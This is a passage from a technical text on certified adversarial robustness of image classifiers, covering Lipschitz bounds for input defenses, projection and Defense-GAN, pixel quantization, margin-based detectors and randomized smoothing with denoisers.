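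Solving K = R/(R − r) for r gives the distance over which a defense with constant K can return inputs to the clean set:

r = R(1 − 1/K).

| K | r | r for two clean points 10 apart (R = 5) | Certified radius from the product LK, compared with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2R | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5R | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8R | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.9R | 4.5 | 10% |

Raising K from 1 to 2 extends the correction to half the reach, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds only another tenth of the reach. No finite K covers the full reach. The last column assumes that the network's margin stays the same. As K rises, the values in that column fall by exactly the share of the reach that r gains.

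For two clean points a distance d apart, the reach R is d/2, so Federer's formula becomes K = d/(d − 2r). This is also the smallest K that the two-point inequality allows for correcting disturbances of size r at both points. Therefore, no constant smaller than Federer's can hold for every set with reach R.

### What the projection undoes

If the clean inputs are isolated points, the projection returns each disturbed input to its original, and r is the correction radius. If they form a curve or a surface, the projection removes only the part of a disturbance that points away from the set. On the circle of radius 10, the projection removes a push of 3 straight outward, but if an attacker slides a point along the circle, the result is a different clean point, and the projection leaves it there. In the worst direction, a disturbance of size 3 produces an output 3.04 away from the original, slightly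 farther than the attacked input was.

That need not cause a classification error, as long as the projection returns a point in the right class. If points in different classes are always at least a distance g apart, a clean input disturbed by less than g/2 is still nearer to its own class than to any other. The projection then returns a clean point in that class, and a network that is correct on all clean inputs classifies it correctly. This holds however large K and L are.

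### One constant, two very different defenses

On the scanned page, exact correction certified a larger radius than the product LK did, and the difference can be far greater. Suppose the clean inputs are 0 and 10 on a line, and the network behind the defense has a certified radius of only 0.5 at each. A defense sends everything up to 4 to 0 and everything from 6 upward to 10, and rises in a straight line in between. The slope of that line is 5, so K is 5 and the product rule certifies a radius of 0.5/5 = 0.1, even though the defense completely removes every disturbance of size up to 4.

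Combining the two arguments gives a better certificate. Let D send everything within r of a clean input a to a itself, and let the network have certified radius ρ at a. If an attack goes a further distance s beyond the corrected zone, the output moves at most Ks away from a, so the decision is safe as long as Ks is less than ρ. The certified radius is therefore at least

r + ρ/K.

In the example, this is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1. For the scanned page, r was 0.2, K was 1.67 and the network's radius was 0.1, so the same formula gives 0.26, exactly where the attack succeeded.

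A different defense with the same K multiplies the input by 5 between 0 and 1, returns 5 from 1 to 9, and climbs from 5 to 10 between 9 and 10. It also leaves both clean inputs unchanged. But if an attack moves the input from 0 to 0.1, this defense returns 0.5, which is enough to defeat the network. The product rule's radius of 0.1 is exactly right for this defense but 41 times too small for the one with the corrected zones. The global constant gives the steepest slope, but not whether that slope is next to the clean inputs or halfway between them. The local constant at the clean inputs distinguishes the two defenses, since it is 0 for the defense with the corrected zones and 5 for this one.

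If the defender's clean set is missing some legitimate photographs, though, exact correction does not cover them, and only the product rule applies.

### The transition strip

A continuous defense must have a steep part, however well the defender places it. Let A and B be two regions of safe inputs, and let g be the smallest distance between them. Suppose that a defense D is continuous and leaves every input in both regions unchanged. Then D sends some inputs to points in the gap, which belong to neither region.

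As the input x moves along a straight line from a point in A to a point in B, the distance from D(x) to A starts at 0, because D leaves the starting point unchanged, and ends at g or more. Since D is continuous, the distance takes every value in between. Whenever it is strictly between 0 and g, D(x) is outside both A and B, because every point of B is at least g from A.

If D has Lipschitz constant K, the inputs with such outputs take up a minimum length. Moving the input by a distance s changes the tracked distance by at most Ks, so the climb from 0 to g requires a stretch of at least

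g/K.

This holds on every straight line between the two regions. For the scanned page, with g = 1 and K = 1.67, the strip must be at least 0.6 wide, and the defense's strip, from 0.2 to 0.8, is exactly that wide. The strip could shrink to 0.1 at K = 10 and to 0.001 at K = 1,000. It never disappears while K is finite, and even a continuous map with no finite K sends some inputs into the gap.

A narrow strip does not protect against an attacker who can see the defense's outputs. Take a line of length g that runs straight across the gap. The attacker tries the midpoint. If its output lies in A, the strip must cross the half of the line nearer B, and vice versa. The attacker then tries the midpoint of that half, and keeps halving the remaining stretch in this way. A stretch whose ends map to different regions must be at least g/K long. Ten halvings would leave a stretch of g/1,024, so at K =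 1,000 the attacker must hit the strip within ten tries.

Whether that is useful depends on the attack. An attacker who can only change a clean photograph by less than the correction radius cannot reach the strip, and a picture halfway between a cat and a truck has no correct label anyway. If a system accepts any input, as a chatbot accepts any prompt, the attacker does not have to stay near the clean inputs. Whether the outputs in the gap are harmful then depends on what the system does there, which the theorem does not determine.

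### What a finite sample can achieve

The full set of clean inputs is never available in practice. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many examples can take its place. They treat each class as a curve or surface in a space with many more dimensions. They also use the word "reach", but for the distance from the data to the nearest point equally close to two classes. This distance, written h here, is half the smallest gap between classes. It does not account for how the curves or surfaces bend, so it is always at least as large as Federer's reach.

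A nearest-neighbor classifier returns the label of the training example closest to the input, which amounts to projecting the input onto the training set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that it withstands every disturbance up to ε if each clean point has a training example of its own class within 2(h − ε). A disturbed input is then at most ε + 2(h − ε) = 2h − ε from some example of its own class, and at least 2h − ε from anything in another class. With h = 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, it is enough for each clean point to have a training example of its own class within a distance of 1.

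They compared this with a model of adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on attacked copies of its training images. The model is a classifier guaranteed only to give a constant answer within h of each training example. It needs examples within h − ε, half the distance allowed before. For two flat parallel sheets with k dimensions each, it therefore needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for k = 20.

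Another of their theorems does involve Federer's reach. For disturbances up to that reach, it bounds the share of slightly disturbed inputs that lie close to some training example. With a fixed number of examples, this share falls toward zero as the dimension of the surrounding space grows. Good results near the training examples therefore don't rule out failures almost everywhere else near the clean set.

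A network that matches the robustness of a perfect projection may also have to be large. For example, suppose two classes form concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, so that h = 1. A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of straight pieces. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, separating the circles takes at least 3 pieces, withstanding disturbances of 0.9 takes at least 8, and withstanding 0.99 takes at least 23. For concentric spheres in higher dimensions, they proved that the number of linear regions in the network must grow exponentially with the dimension as the disturbance approaches h.

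Their experiments support projection as a defense against ordinary attacks. Projection removes disturbances at right angles to the data. On the concentric circles, between 88% and 97% of the attacks on normally trained networks pointed within 10 degrees of that direction, depending on the dimension of the surrounding space. On two parallel planes, the nearest-neighbor classifier made no mistakes under attack with 450 training examples, while adversarially trained networks were less robust even with 6,498.

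The result on MNIST's handwritten digits is weaker evidence because the attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, not the nearest-neighbor classifier. When the attacks could change each pixel by 0.5, they reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbor classifier still got 78% of the same images right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed attacks for the nearest-neighbor classifier, and those attacks did fool it.

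A defender who picks the nearest clean point by one distance may get little protection against changes measured by another. For example, when the two classes lie on concentric spheres, the boundary that stays as far as possible from both, measured by the largest change to any coordinate, comes very close to the inner sphere in Euclidean distance. As the dimension d grows, the Euclidean robustness of this boundary falls to the order of 1/√d of the best possible.

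### Projecting onto a generative model

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the unknown set of clean images with the outputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two networks. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Once trained on clean images, the generator can in principle produce anything that resembles them, but not an attacker's pattern.

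Defense-GAN searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier. No formula gives the closest image, so the defense starts from ten random codes, improves each with 200 steps of gradient descent and keeps the best. The classifier needs no retraining.

Defense-GAN's results looked excellent in May 2018. On MNIST, three kinds of attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99.7% on clean digits to between 14.1% and 21.7%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy under attack was 98.8% or 98.9%, even though the attacker knew the classifier, the defense and its random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues credited the 200-step search, because an attacker computing how each pixel affects the answer has to trace that effect back through every step. But in tests with attacks made on a substitute network, more search steps eventually lowered accuracy, because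 the better reconstructions retained some of the attack. This pointed to a weakness, since it should not happen if the generator can produce only clean images.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the defense again. They found latent codes whose images looked like a given digit but received the wrong label. Even a perfect projection would not protect against these images, because they are already outputs of the generator and would be returned unchanged. Defense-GAN's imprecise search gave it some protection because it did not reliably return such images intact. A different attack, which replaces the defense with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, reduced its accuracy to 55%.

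Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) closed the remaining gap in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They too searched among the generator's outputs near a given digit, but looked for images that the classifier would still get wrong after a small random change. Such images are still misclassified when the defense's search is imprecise. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used and to 5% with the recommended settings. The attacks changed images by a Euclidean length of at most about 4.0. The original tests had allowed a change of 0.3 in each of the 784 pixels, or a length of up to 8.4, so larger changes do not explain the later attacks' success.

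The transition strip helps explain why a generator produces images that are not clean. A generator is a continuous map, and its latent codes usually come from a single connected region, so its outputs form a connected set even if the clean data do not. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives an example in which the data are only two numbers, −2 and 2, and the latent codes are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A perfect generator would jump from −2 to 2 at the middle of that range, but a continuous one must pass through every value in between. If its slope is at most 40, the crossing takes up at least 0.1 of the range's length of 2, so at least 5% of its outputs are neither −2 nor 2.

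*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a general version. The result assumes that the latent codes come from fewer Gaussian clusters than the data have separate pieces, and that the classes lie far enough apart compared with the noise in the data. Under these conditions, any continuous generator produces some points where the density of its outputs is above a certain threshold but the density of the real data is below it. Projecting an input onto the generator's outputs can end at such a point. A single Gaussian, the usual choice, meets the condition on the number of clusters whenever the data have at least two separate pieces.

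Jalal and colleagues also bounded how far apart a projection of this kind can send two inputs, without using a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the defense rejects every input that it would have to move by η or more. If an attack of size ε gets through, the triangle inequality keeps the outputs for the clean and the attacked image within

2η + ε

of each other. The bound holds even when the search misses the nearest image, but it does not shrink to zero with the attack. With η = 0.5, an attack of size 0.01 could still move the output by 1.01. The classifier behind the defense would need a certified radius larger than that.

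Jalal and colleagues concluded that projection alone does not protect a classifier from an attacker who knows the defense. They instead used the generator to find pairs of similar images for which the classifier gave different outputs, and trained the classifier on them. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, this gave 96.26% accuracy on MNIST under attacks of Euclidean length up to 1.5, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. This protection comes from the trained network and does not use an input defense.

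More recent work on repairing inputs often uses diffusion models instead of GANs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) distinguishes methods like Defense-GAN, which project an input onto a learned set of clean images, from methods that move it toward regions where clean data are more common. The paper aims for a deterministic purifier that remains reliable when the attacker knows every detail of it.

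## Quantizers and rejecting filters: defenses with no finite constant

Some defenses are discontinuous by design. A quantizer replaces every value with the nearest of a few permitted levels, and a rejecting filter either passes an input on unchanged or refuses it. As with rounding at 0.5 on the scanned page, neither has a finite Lipschitz constant K, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the output jump.

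### Rounding pixel values

Suppose a quantizer rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of q = 1/8, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.031. The rounded value changes at the midpoints between levels, which are 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.3125 and so on. A value of 0.26 becomes 0.25. The attacker can raise it to 0.291 at most, which also becomes 0.25, so the quantizer erases the change. A value of 0.30 also becomes 0.25, but the attacker can raise it to 0.331, which becomes 0.375. The quantizer has turned a change of 0.031 into one of 0.125, about four times as large.

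An attacker can push a value across an edge if the value lies within 8/255 of that edge. Each of the eight edges therefore has an exposed zone 16/255 wide, and together the zones cover 128/255 of the range from 0 to 1. If pixel values are evenly spread, about half of them are exposed.

Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a disturbance of length 1.74. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change, about 1,540 numbers cross an edge, and the length after rounding is 4.9. With random directions, only a quarter of the numbers cross, but the length still doubles to about 3.5.

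If the clean values lie exactly on the levels, however, rounding undoes every disturbance below 1/16 per pixel, and no defense with a finite K can do the same. This bound is the reach of the set of levels.

### What a jump avoids and what it costs

Only a continuous defense must have a transition strip. On the scanned page, rounding at 0.5 turns every input into 0 or 1, leaving no strip. Bhatt and colleagues also assume continuity when they prove that a defense that rewrites prompts must leave some unsafe ones unsafe, but their parallel results for discrete inputs do not need this assumption.

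Without a finite K, the product LK gives no certificate, even if the network behind the defense has L = 1. The local constant doesn't help by itself, because it is 0 everywhere inside a cell, however close the nearest edge is.

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave a certificate for quantizers that needs no Lipschitz constant. For each pixel, the defender lists every level to which it could be rounded after a change of at most ε. The list includes any level that is less than 2ε farther from the pixel than the nearest level, because an attack can move the pixel ε closer to that level and ε away from the nearest one. The defender then runs the network on every image that can be made by choosing one listed level for each pixel. If the network labels all of these images correctly, no attack of that size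 can succeed.

This works well on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white and most lists contain a single level. With two levels and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Chen and colleagues certified 96.4% of the test images, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method. But each undecided pixel doubles the number of pictures to check, and they gave up on images with more than 25 to 30 such pixels. At 0.2 per pixel they could certify only 25%, because 74% of the images would have taken too much computation to check.

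Rounding MNIST to two levels also stopped many actual attacks. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the accuracy of an ordinary network rose from 0% to 75.4%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 92.7% to 97.3%. On CIFAR-10 it helped much less:

| Levels per color | Ordinary network, clean | Under attack (2/255) | Adversarially trained network, clean | Under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
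| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 87.1% | 47.1% |
| 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% | 74.6% | 34.3% |

Retraining the ordinary network on two-level images raised its accuracy to 80.4% on clean images and to 46.4% under attacks with changes of only 2/255. For the adversarially trained network, no number of levels raised accuracy under attack by more than two percentage points.

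Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the pixel values lie. In a typical MNIST image, only about 47 of the 784 pixels could move to the other level. CIFAR-10 colors form no separate clusters. A quantizer with few levels merges colors that the network needs to tell apart, while one with many levels has edges so close together that an attacker can cross them easily. Even with 300 colors chosen to suit the data, an attack could turn a typical image into about 300^276 different rounded pictures, and the adversarially trained network reached 46.9%.

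### Thermometer codes and JPEG compression

Thermometer encoding writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes often leave the code unchanged. For example, 0.72 and 0.75 have the same code (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). But a change that crosses one threshold, however small, switches one entry and moves the code by a Euclidean distance of 1. Crossing four thresholds moves it by √4 = 2, so codes for similar values remain closer together than codes for very different ones. Since the output is not an image, the network must be trained on these codes.

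JPEG compression splits a picture into square blocks and expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern instead of the pixel values, most heavily for the fine patterns. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defenses, compares the effect to selective blurring. Unlike a true blur, which is linear and has a finite K, JPEG has no finite K because its output jumps whenever the strength of a pattern crosses a rounding edge. In a grayscale picture, converting pixels to pattern strengths preserves Euclidean length, so a jump of one rounding step changes the block by the length of that step, spread over all its pixels.

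### How missing gradients made quantizers look strong

Attack programs usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. A quantizer's output is constant inside a cell, so the gradient is zero there, and at an edge it doesn't exist. Athalye and colleagues call missing or misleading gradients like these "obfuscated gradients". An attack program that relies on the gradient gets stuck, and the tester may mistake this for robustness. Someone who estimated K by sampling slopes would make the same mistake, because almost every sample would be 0.

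In 2018 Athalye and colleagues retested nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. They used smooth approximations to get usable gradients and averaged over any randomness in the defense.

Thermometer encoding had seemed to give 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255). In the new test it gave 0%, no better than an ordinary network. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% in the earlier test to 30% in the new one. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with an attack too weak to prepare the network for stronger ones.

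Five input transformations tested together on ImageNet included bit-depth reduction (rounding pixel values) and JPEG compression. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy later fell to 0%.

The original thermometer results had contained a warning sign. Attacks built on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while attacks built with full access to the defended network left it at 80%. More access should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attacks must have been failing for technical reasons.

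### A small constant in front of the jump

Rounding erases disturbances that are small compared with a cell, so a designer can try to shrink disturbances before rounding. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) studied rounding inside networks, where engineers round intermediate values to save memory and computing time. They found that rounding the first layer's outputs to 3 bits reduced the distance between those for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images when attacks were small, but increased it for attacks above 3/255 per pixel. Later layers enlarge disturbances further, which pushes more values across a cell's edge.

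5-bit rounding barely changed their network's accuracy on clean images (94.7%, compared with 94.8% without rounding) but lowered its accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. They then trained the network with a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. Accuracy under attack rose to 51.8% with rounding and 49.1% without, so rounding now helped slightly. The attack took a single gradient step, and stronger attacks would probably lower these accuracies under attack.

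*Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) describes an input defense built on the same principle. An encoder network turns the image into a latent code of 64 numbers, and a training penalty holds the encoder's slope near a chosen K. A quantizer turns each number into +1 if it lies between −0.674 and 0.674, and into −1 otherwise. A decoder network then generates a clean image from these 64 bits. Random noise added to the latent code during training trains the decoder to return the same image for nearby codes.

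A small encoder constant makes the cells wider when measured by how far the image must change to leave them. With K = 0.1, a latent number that lies 0.3 from a threshold cannot cross it unless the image changes by at least 3. But the guarantee for all 64 bits is limited by the latent number closest to a threshold. If the 64 numbers follow a standard normal distribution, as the design intends, that distance is typically only about 0.012. All the bits are then certain to stay the same only for image changes up to about 0.12, and beyond that the decoder has to tolerate some wrong bits.

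Kyatham and colleagues calculate that each bit flips with a probability of 1.9% when K = 0.1 and the attack has size 0.3. This is too optimistic for the attacks they consider, which change each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by up to 0.3. The Euclidean length of such an attack can reach 8.4, so the latent code can move by 0.84 rather than 0.03. They also treat the shift in each number in the code as fixed in advance, whereas an attacker would choose it to flip as many bits as possible.

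The assumptions are also hard to reconcile. Two MNIST images are at most 28 apart, so an encoder with K = 0.1 places their codes at most 2.8 apart, but two random lists of 64 standard normal numbers are typically about 11 apart. Either the true constant is larger than 0.1, or most of the spread comes from the added noise and carries no information about the image.

The defense reached 83.7% accuracy on MNIST and 57.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, against an attack aimed at the whole system. Defense-GAN reached 55.2% and 39.4%. The attack used a smooth approximation of the quantizer to get around the missing gradients, but again it took only one step. A better attack later reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55% to 3%, so these results don't establish that the hybrid is robust.

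### Refusing instead of repairing

A rejecting filter doesn't have to recover the clean image from an attacked one. It passes accepted inputs through unchanged, so it has K = 1 between any two of them, and its output jumps where acceptance changes to refusal.

This allows protection over larger distances. On the scanned page, a filter that accepts only the exact values 0 and 1 catches every disturbance smaller than 1. A defense that repairs pixels cannot protect beyond 0.5, because at that distance a disturbed black pixel and a disturbed white one look the same.

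Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the factor of two in this example holds generally. A detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier searches within ε/2 of its input for a point the detector accepts, and returns the network's label for that point. If the input is a clean image perturbed by at most ε/2, the accepted point is at most ε from the clean image, so the detector would have rejected it if the network had mislabeled it. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof provides a check on published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which makes those results hard to believe.

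### A detector based on margins

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, from October 2026, derives a detector from the same facts as the certified radius. Let x be a clean image with margin q(x), and let x̂ be an attacked copy at most ε away that gets a different label with margin q(x̂). Between x and x̂, the original class goes from leading the new one by at least q(x) to trailing it by at least q(x̂). A move of length ε can change the gap between two scores by at most √2 · Lε, so

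q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · Lε.

A successful attack therefore leaves the network with a margin of at most √2 · Lε. A filter that refuses every input with a margin at or below this bound catches every successful attack up to size ε, whatever method produced it. It also refuses clean images with small margins. On SortNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with L = 1, it refused 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.

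The paper compares these rates with those of a filter that refuses any input whose certified radius is below ε, which refused 59% of clean images at ε = 0.3. But dividing the margin rule by √2 · L gives exactly this filter, so the difference in rates must come from how the radii were computed. With a better classifier, the filter would refuse fewer images. With the classifier by Hu and colleagues, which certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, it would refuse at most 18.3% at that distance.

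Ordinary networks have no useful global L, so the detector estimates a local one. Starting from the input z, it searches within ε for a point z′ where the network's chosen class loses its lead. Let q(z′) be that class's lead at z′, which is negative once another class has overtaken it. The estimate is

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε),

and the detector refuses z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the condition is simply q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector refuses an input whenever its search takes away the chosen class's lead within ε.

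The detector rejects an input if its search finds a point within ε with a different label. The clean original of an attacked image is such a point, so the detector misses an attack only if the search fails. But it also falsely rejects every clean image that the search can push into another class, and there are many such images for an ordinary network.

Because a search can fail, the certificate requires L′ to be at least as large as the constant for the actual pair of images,

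L* = (q(x) + q(x̂)) / (√2 · dist(x, x̂)).

For an attack of the full size ε, this means the search must find a point at least as deep inside another class as the clean image is inside its own. The defender cannot check this during deployment because L* depends on the unknown clean image. The certified shares below come from tests in which the clean image was known.

A second version of the detector also moves from z to the nearby point with the largest margin. Attacked images lie close to a class boundary, so they tend to be far from such a point. The table gives results for this version, except for SortNet, whose L is exactly 1, so it needs no estimate. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are standard image classifiers, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer for images.

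| Network and images | ε | Attacks refused | Attacks refused with a certificate | Clean images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 75.0% | 29.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 63.8% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 76.3% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
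| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

No attacks designed with the detector in mind succeeded on CIFAR-10, and at most 0.9% did on ImageNet. But these attacks reduced the certified share to between 5% and 33%, because they target points with large margins, which makes L* larger. A more thorough search raised the certified share back to between 67.5% and 99%, but it required more computation and caused somewhat more false rejections.

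False rejections are the main obstacle to using the detector. At ε = 0.5, a system built on the ordinary VGG16 would turn away nearly all its legitimate users. Adversarial training of the same network reduced false rejections from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still refused at least 99% of attacks.

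## Adding noise before classification: the noise level sets the constant

The product rule gives no guarantee for a defense whose output jumps. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by classifying many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returning the most common class. A small change to the input shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies assigned to each class also changes gradually, even if the network itself switches abruptly between classes.

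The usual version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender chooses σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1). To classify an image x, the defender adds random noise to x, optionally runs a denoiser, and classifies the result. The defender repeats this with new noise each time and takes the majority answer. The base classifier is everything applied after the noise, including any denoiser, and the smoothed classifier is the majority vote over the base classifier's answers.

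The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, while the certified radii are mostly below 1. This σ is about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, higher than the maximum of 50 in the tests of nonexpansive denoisers.

### Why the constant is 1/σ

Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns a particular class to a noisy copy of x. An attacker tries to lower this probability by adding a disturbance δ of length |δ| to x. The certificate must hold even for the base classifier whose probability drops the most.

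In that worst case, the class occupies the points that the noise reaches more easily from x than from x + δ. How much more easily depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so these points fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. If the class has probability p(x) before the attack, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) away from x. The attack shortens that distance by |δ|, so for any base classifier

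p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − |δ|/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearranging gives

Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≤ |δ|/σ.

The same holds with the two inputs swapped, so the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this form of the result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

A class with more than half the votes wins whatever happens among the others, and Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0. The class therefore keeps its majority until the attack has pushed its score down to 0. Dividing the score by its constant, as in the margin certificate, gives

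certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the two-class bound, which treats all other classes as one. If the defender also knows the runner-up's probability q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), because the attack can lower Φ⁻¹(p) and raise Φ⁻¹(q) by up to |δ|/σ each.

Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. The probability p itself has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, using p would certify a radius of only 0.31, compared with 0.58 using Φ⁻¹(p).

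### The denoiser's own constant does not enter

The proof depends on the base classifier only through p, so the classifier and any denoiser inside it can be steep, discontinuous or even random. By choosing σ, the defender sets the Lipschitz constant of the averaged decision, not that of the denoiser or the network.

On the scanned page, rounding at 0.5 has no finite K. With noise of σ = 0.25, a clean black pixel still rounds to black as long as the noise stays below 0.5, which is two standard deviations. This happens with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, so the certified radius is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, exactly the distance at which the majority changes.

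Only the average over many rounds of noise is smooth, so the constant comes from the averaging and not from the noise step alone. Within one round, adding the same noise pattern to two images leaves the distance between them unchanged (K = 1), but the denoiser and classifier can then enlarge the difference by any amount.

A denoiser's success against random noise is weak evidence of robustness when the denoiser is used on its own. With smoothing, that success determines p, which determines the radius of a guarantee that holds in every direction, so the denoiser does not have to find or remove the attack.

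### A smaller constant helps only if the classifier survives the noise

More noise lowers the constant but makes the image harder to recognize. For example, the base classifier might classify 99% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25 but 70% at σ = 1.

| σ | Constant 1/σ | p | Score Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

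Quadrupling the noise cuts the constant to a quarter, but the score falls by a larger factor, so the radius shrinks. To match the radius at σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to label about 72% of the noisy copies correctly at σ = 1.

The black pixel's certified radius does not depend on σ, because the pixel has a boundary on one side only. At σ = 0.5, p is Φ(1), or 84%, and the radius is again 0.5. If the clean values are instead 0, 1 and 2, and the defense rounds to the nearest, the value 1 has boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5, and noise can carry it across either. Its certified radius is 0.42 at σ = 0.25 and 0.24 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, only 38% of copies round to 1, so the two-class bound certifies nothing, although the formula that includes the runner-up class still gives a radius of 0.10. A photograph has class boundaries in many directions, so strong noise is more likely to carry it across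 one of them.

Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet. Their network at σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. The network at σ = 1 classified only 44% correctly but certified 12% at a radius of 3, where the network at σ = 0.25 could not certify any images.

Larger images tolerate more noise. If every pixel of a picture becomes a block of 4 by 4 identical pixels, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large for the same p. The certified radius then grows fourfold, and so does the Euclidean length of any given change to the picture.

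### From custom denoisers to diffusion models

An ordinary network is rarely trained on heavy noise and classifies very noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Both methods require training a new network.

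*Denoised Smoothing* left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser for each noise level. The best results came from training the denoiser to preserve the label the classifier gave the clean picture, rather than only to make the denoised picture look like the clean one. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. When the defender could not see inside the classifier and trained the denoiser on substitute networks, the certified accuracy was 31%. Training on substitutes made it possible to put the defense in front of commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others.

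*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a better denoiser from image generation, a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths, and normally generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The defense instead denoises each noisy copy in a single step. If the model's noisy training images have the form √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise, the defender picks the noise setting at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy copy by √α. One step took less computation than the full sequence and gave higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the later steps add fresh noise and so can only destroy information about the original.

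Using an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, up from the previous best of 57%. But at radius 3 they certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained networks. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion step and raised the best result at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

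| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
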